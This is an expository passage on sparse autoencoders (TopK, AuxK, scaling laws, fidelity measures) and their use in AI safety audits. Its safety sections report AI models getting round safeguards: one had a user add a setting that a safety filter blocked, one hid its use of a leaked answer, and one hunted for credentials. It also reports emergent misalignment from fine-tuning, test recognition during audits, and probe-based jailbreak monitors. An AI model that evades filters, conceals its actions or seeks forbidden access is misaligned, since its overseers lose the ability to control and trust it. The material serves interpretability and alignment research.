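z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

If the encoder uses the same three directions, it computes −1, 2 and −1 for this face. With k = 1, TopK keeps the 2 and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is exact, and no penalty shrinks the latent below 2. Researchers also no longer need to search for the λ that gives the sparsity they want.

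Interference can still distort the strengths TopK assigns. For a face with both smiling and sunglasses, each at strength 1, TopK with k = 2 picks the right two latents but gives each a value of 0.5. Refitting the strengths while keeping the same two latents raises both to 1. Gao and colleagues tried such a refit, which is also a step in k-SVD, on trained autoencoders. It tended to increase the latent values in the L1 autoencoders, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in the TopK ones. Reconstruction improved in both cases, but the refitted L1 autoencoders closed only part of the gap to TopK, so shrinkage can't account for all of TopK's advantage.

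### Dead latents

Most of the latents in a very large autoencoder can go unused. Under TopK, a latent that is never in the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so the training signal cannot improve it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens. They cited an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

They used two remedies:

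- **Tied initialization.** Each latent's encoder weights start out parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially responds to the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction. The two can drift apart during training.
- **An auxiliary loss, AuxK.** The program takes the error e = x − x̂ left by the active latents and tries to rebuild it from a limited number of dead ones, typically the 512 with the largest values. If their reconstruction is ê, training adds a small multiple, typically 1/32, of ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss. Dead latents thus receive a training signal that pushes them towards whatever the autoencoder is missing.

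AuxK increased computation by only about 10%. In the largest autoencoder, 7% of the latents were dead. In tests without either remedy, the share reached 90% in a smaller autoencoder, which had 2 million latents and was trained on GPT-2 small.

### Sixteen million latents and how they did in tests

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Some of its latents respond to the same concept in several languages or to technical subjects such as algebraic rings. OpenAI displayed one that responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

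Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller autoencoders and found that the error falls predictably with size. For GPT-4, they fitted the formula

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k),

where n is the number of latents and L is the error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation vector. With their fitted constants and k = 32, ten times as many latents reduce the first term by about 31%. The second term doesn't contain n, and for k = 32 it comes to about 0.20. If the formula held at any size, a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained however many latents one added.

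The formula can't hold forever, because a large enough autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible vector, but such a dictionary would be useless. The team suspected that part of GPT-4's activations has little structure or is noise, which would be hard to capture with more latents. They did not fully understand the remaining error, and low reconstruction error was never the goal in itself, so they tested the latents in other ways.

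The team tested whether the autoencoder had found features that people would expect, using 61 yes-or-no tasks such as recognizing French text or deciding whether a person is an athlete. For each task, they fitted a linear probe to every latent separately and recorded the best result. Single latents did substantially better than single channels of the residual stream (the individual numbers in the activation vector). A large dictionary has more candidates to choose from, which may explain some of its advantage. The choice of tasks also assumes that we know which features are natural.

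Gao and colleagues distrusted the 2023 score for explanations. The explanation "stop" had scored highly for a unit that responds only to the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". They instead generated simple word patterns for each latent and counted both missed activations and false alarms. In GPT-2 small, the patterns for TopK latents matched over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as those for L1 latents, with slightly more false alarms.

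They also switched off GPT-2 small's latents one at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the possible output tokens. On their scale, a change spread evenly over every token scores 100%. Latents scored 10 to 14%, while channels of the residual stream scored 60%, close to the 64% expected from random numbers. A latent's effects are therefore much more specific than a channel's. This stopped being true at k = 512, when the number of active latents approached the stream's 768 channels.

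### Keeping 98.2% and losing 90%

One test replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and ran the rest of the network as usual. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute, even though the autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity.

The fidelity measure is

(L_zero − L_auto) / (L_zero − L_GPT-4),

where L_GPT-4 is the normal prediction loss, L_auto is the loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when every number in the residual stream at that point is set to zero. Zeroing the stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose it raises the loss by 10 units (a made-up figure). A score of 98.2% still leaves the loss 0.18 units too high. Language models improve so slowly with extra compute that a difference which looks small on this scale can represent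 most of the cost of training.

Bricken and colleagues had used the same kind of measure when they reported that their 4,096 features recovered 79% of what their layer contributed. They zeroed one layer's output rather than the whole stream, so the 79% can't be compared with the 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic (tied to a single concept). They had also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), added that there was no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid, and that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Even then, the latents would describe the activations at one point in the network without explaining how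 the network computes or uses them.

### What Goh contributed

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Goh "suggested using TopK, and contributed intuitions about TopK, AuxK, and optimization". Leo Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the experiments on scaling and design, including those on TopK and AuxK. OpenAI's post lists Goh in the acknowledgments rather than among its four authors. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had already proposed TopK autoencoders in 2013.

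Still, Goh's suggestion resembles the orthogonal matching pursuit he used in 2016, which also limits the number of parts in advance and doesn't penalize their strengths. But orthogonal matching pursuit chooses atoms one at a time and refits the strengths after each choice, while TopK selects all its latents at once from a single pass through the encoder. Goh's search also allowed negative strengths, whereas the latents TopK keeps are almost always positive. Gao and colleagues cite the 2016 essay as earlier work on finding features, but they don't say that it led to TopK, so that connection is an inference from the similarity of the methods.

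### Designs since TopK

One flaw in TopK, which Gao and colleagues had pointed out, is that it gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the text. BatchTopK, a variant from later in 2024, instead keeps the kB largest latents across a batch of B activation vectors, so some vectors can have more than k and others fewer (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* builds on this design by also learning how long each feature tends to last across a text.

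JumpReLU autoencoders use thresholds during training as well, and penalize the number of active latents rather than their size. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps TopK but adds two penalties that encourage sparsity before selection. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites two more departures. Matryoshka autoencoders (2025) nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to learn both broad and detailed features. Transcoders (2024) predict a layer's output from its input, so their latents describe what the layer computes.

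None of these has fully replaced TopK. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, used it to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. TopK was still the default in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* in November 2026, with k set to 64.

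## Whether sparse features have helped to make AI systems safer

In its 2024 post on GPT-4, OpenAI argued for sparse features by comparing language models with cars. Engineers can judge a car's safety from the specifications of its parts, but nobody designs the parts of a neural network. OpenAI hoped that features would soon help people monitor and steer language models, and that interpretability would eventually increase trust in powerful models "by giving strong assurances about their behavior".

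The forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a related idea of Olah's. If developers can see that a network has learned a dangerous substitute for its intended goal, they can discard the network and train another. The post adds that this works only while the network isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance".

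In his published work, Goh describes methods and findings but states no position on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. These hopes are therefore those of OpenAI, Olah and Amodei.

The argument for assurances depends on four conditions. An auditor might check a model for deception by watching a latent labelled "deception". The dictionary has to cover every kind of deception that matters. The latent has to respond to the model's own deception, not to any story about a liar. It has to influence the model's behavior, or turning it down will achieve nothing. And the auditor has to learn more from it than from an easier method, such as reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe. Coverage was already a problem in 2024, when GPT-4 performed far worse with its autoencoder's reconstructions in place of its real activations.

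### Personas behind emergent misalignment

The best evidence that latents influence dangerous behavior comes from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

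To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much each latent's average activation has risen.
2. Take 1,000 latents with large increases. Add each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and see whether the answers become malicious.
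3. Keep the ten latents with the strongest effect, at strengths that leave no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models and see whether the answers improve.

The most powerful of the ten latents responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that tell the model to play a role. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

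Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed bad examples into good ones, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The tests detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Across all the models in the main comparison, the rise in the latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. But those models had all been briefly fine-tuned on either correct or incorrect answers, so the comparison can't show how often the latent would raise a false alarm after the more varied training of a commercial model.

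The team acknowledged that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehavior, had questions that brought it out and could grade the answers automatically. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A person reading the list might have noticed them. The team didn't know how well people could then identify which latents cause harm without a test for that harm.

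Simpler methods also revealed some of this. Reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The team also repaired the model trained on insecure code without using latents, by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues reported that, in their experience, they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler ways of studying activations, but they didn't test this in a controlled comparison.

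Later work supports the main finding. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several relate to a helpful assistant, and the researchers found that these contribute to aligned behavior. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) traced misaligned answers to particular latents.

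*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the approach to other models, whose misalignment rates after fine-tuning ranged from 17% to 35%. In every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, and features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment. Many concerned the structure of the conversation or particular tokens, and the researchers had to sort the features by hand.

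### Sparse features in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has used sparse features on models before releasing them. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), its researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, such as deleting evidence before an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, but in over 80% of the scenarios it also said that the scenario looked like a test, so the researchers wanted to know whether it would behave equally well if it didn't recognize the tests.

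They selected directions that might represent this recognition and subtracted them from the activations. Ten of the directions came from a sparse autoencoder, and four came from contrastive pairs, a much simpler method. For example, subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" gives one direction.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9%, while ten randomly chosen features produced no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a rate of about 11% without any subtraction. The effect was only a few percent in tests of research sabotage, and there was none in tests of financial crime.

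The comparison with random features shows that disturbing the activations isn't enough to produce the effect. Some directions might still combine recognition of tests with ethical caution, so that subtracting them removes both. Anthropic thought this unlikely, given what the features respond to, but couldn't rule it out.

For this purpose, the autoencoder may not have been necessary. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, a direction from a single contrastive pair worked best. However, a contrastive pair requires someone to choose the concept beforehand. With the autoencoder, Anthropic's researchers had found four of the ten features without doing so, by looking for those that became more active on alignment tests as training progressed. One of these four, "fake or suspicious content", had some of the strongest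 effects in longer audits.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed sparse features among the "practical tools" of its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that these features can add information to a transcript but can also be hard to interpret. In one episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to have the user add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither.

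Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it considered this wrong. A second tool, which translates activations into sentences, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. An auditor could easily read too much into a label like "policy violation" and conclude that the model was knowingly doing wrong.

In another episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and used it without saying so. Features for avoiding suspicion became active as it widened its margin of error to hide what it had done. The model's written reasoning was just as revealing, since it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

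Steering also had unexpected results. In an episode where the model was searching a computer's memory for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, the researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The search became less likely, often because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggested that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. Knowing that a feature influences a behavior doesn't tell an auditor whether to strengthen or weaken it.

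The researchers also tried to explain why training had made some kinds of misbehavior more common. They struggled to attribute the changes to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages of training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better.

### When a linear probe does better

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take much less compute, on a task that developers already care about. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a small language model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The team had expected a classifier that uses only a few latents to pick up the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. It should then work better on unfamiliar prompts than a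 linear probe, which can use every number in the activation vector.

The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks not seen in training. Some of the harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, such as a request to repeat a harmful-looking text in capital letters. They measured how reliably each classifier ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

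The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers using a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. Those using around 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another test showed that the autoencoder's reconstructions had lost some of the necessary information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A safety monitor especially needs to be accurate on unfamiliar prompts, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

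The result could mean that the autoencoder failed to learn the right concepts, or that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues said they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should perform best in this comparison. They gave the work lower priority partly because other groups had also reported negative results in probing, in steering models and in removing knowledge from them. They speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

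One of those groups, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), had tried probing on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but no combination of methods that included them consistently beat combinations without them. The team wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong alternative. A study at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse, because its classifier could collect evidence from the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder classifiers that do this didn't consistently beat other probes that also draw on the whole prompt.

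Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody has already thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts this point. It calls sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommends building a dataset when the target is clear. It lists as one of their successes an exercise in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others, who had not been told the goal, tried to find it.

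Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind. They found that one of their best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws without an autoencoder, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. So sparse autoencoders aren't guaranteed an advantage even in discovery, and nobody has yet measured that advantage as carefully as their disadvantage in detection.

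### Back to neurons

Other researchers have questioned whether finding circuits requires a new dictionary of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are" to match the subject of a sentence. Transluce, a research group that works on overseeing AI systems, produced the study.

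To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at its average activation and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They defined

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with everything frozen. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 with everything frozen (made-up figures), faithfulness is 0.9. They also froze the circuit and left the rest working. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then disappear.

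Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests and were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the layer's output, where a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence eliminated the remaining difference. Using neurons also requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error.

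Arora and colleagues undermine the assumption that researchers have to analyze something other than neurons to find a small set of causes. Their result doesn't imply that each neuron has one meaning, because a polysemantic neuron can still belong to a small circuit for one of its meanings, as long as the others don't occur in the test sentences. The researchers also knew which behavior they wanted to explain.

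OpenAI has tried changing the network itself. Goh had suggested in 2023 making the activations sparse, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the connections sparse. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains, so each neuron has few connections to trace. Goh is listed as contributing only discussion and feedback to this project.

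The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit decides whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. An early layer computes two numbers. One shows where a quotation mark opened the text, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
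2. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Another circuit tracks lists inside lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. The team realized that a very long list would dilute this average and predicted that the model would then close the brackets wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label on a latent, because the team predicted a mistake that nobody had yet observed.

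Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. In the forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they said their main aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They suggested that such pairs could be used to study a narrow subject like deception, but so far they have used them only to change things like which quotation mark the ordinary model prints.

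*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### The ambitious and the pragmatic position

By the end of 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were drawing different conclusions from this record. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He saw no way to gain a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy very powerful ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described his team's move toward problems with measurable results on current models.

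*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely autoencoders reconstruct activations. They couldn't tell how much a given improvement in error mattered, and felt they had learned far more from practical tasks.

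Leo Gao, who worked on both the GPT-4 autoencoders and the weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious position as his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who understands why the fix works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. He proposed starting small, with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, and using the lessons from it to build the next one.

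One commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could understand every detail of a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The same commenter still wanted the ambitious work to continue, because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems. Another commenter pointed out that training a model against a simple detector rewards the model for hiding what the detector is meant to find. This is a serious problem for linear probes, however well they score today, and it would be one for latents too unless researchers understood the model well enough to notice the hiding.

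Practical tests may also select the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability has disadvantages that methods ignoring a model's internals avoid, so judging both by the same results favors work that improves scores over work that produces understanding. This is a fair objection to dropping a method after it loses a few comparisons. But researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability have no result yet to weigh against those losses. Gao himself wrote that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures of understanding his field can devise.
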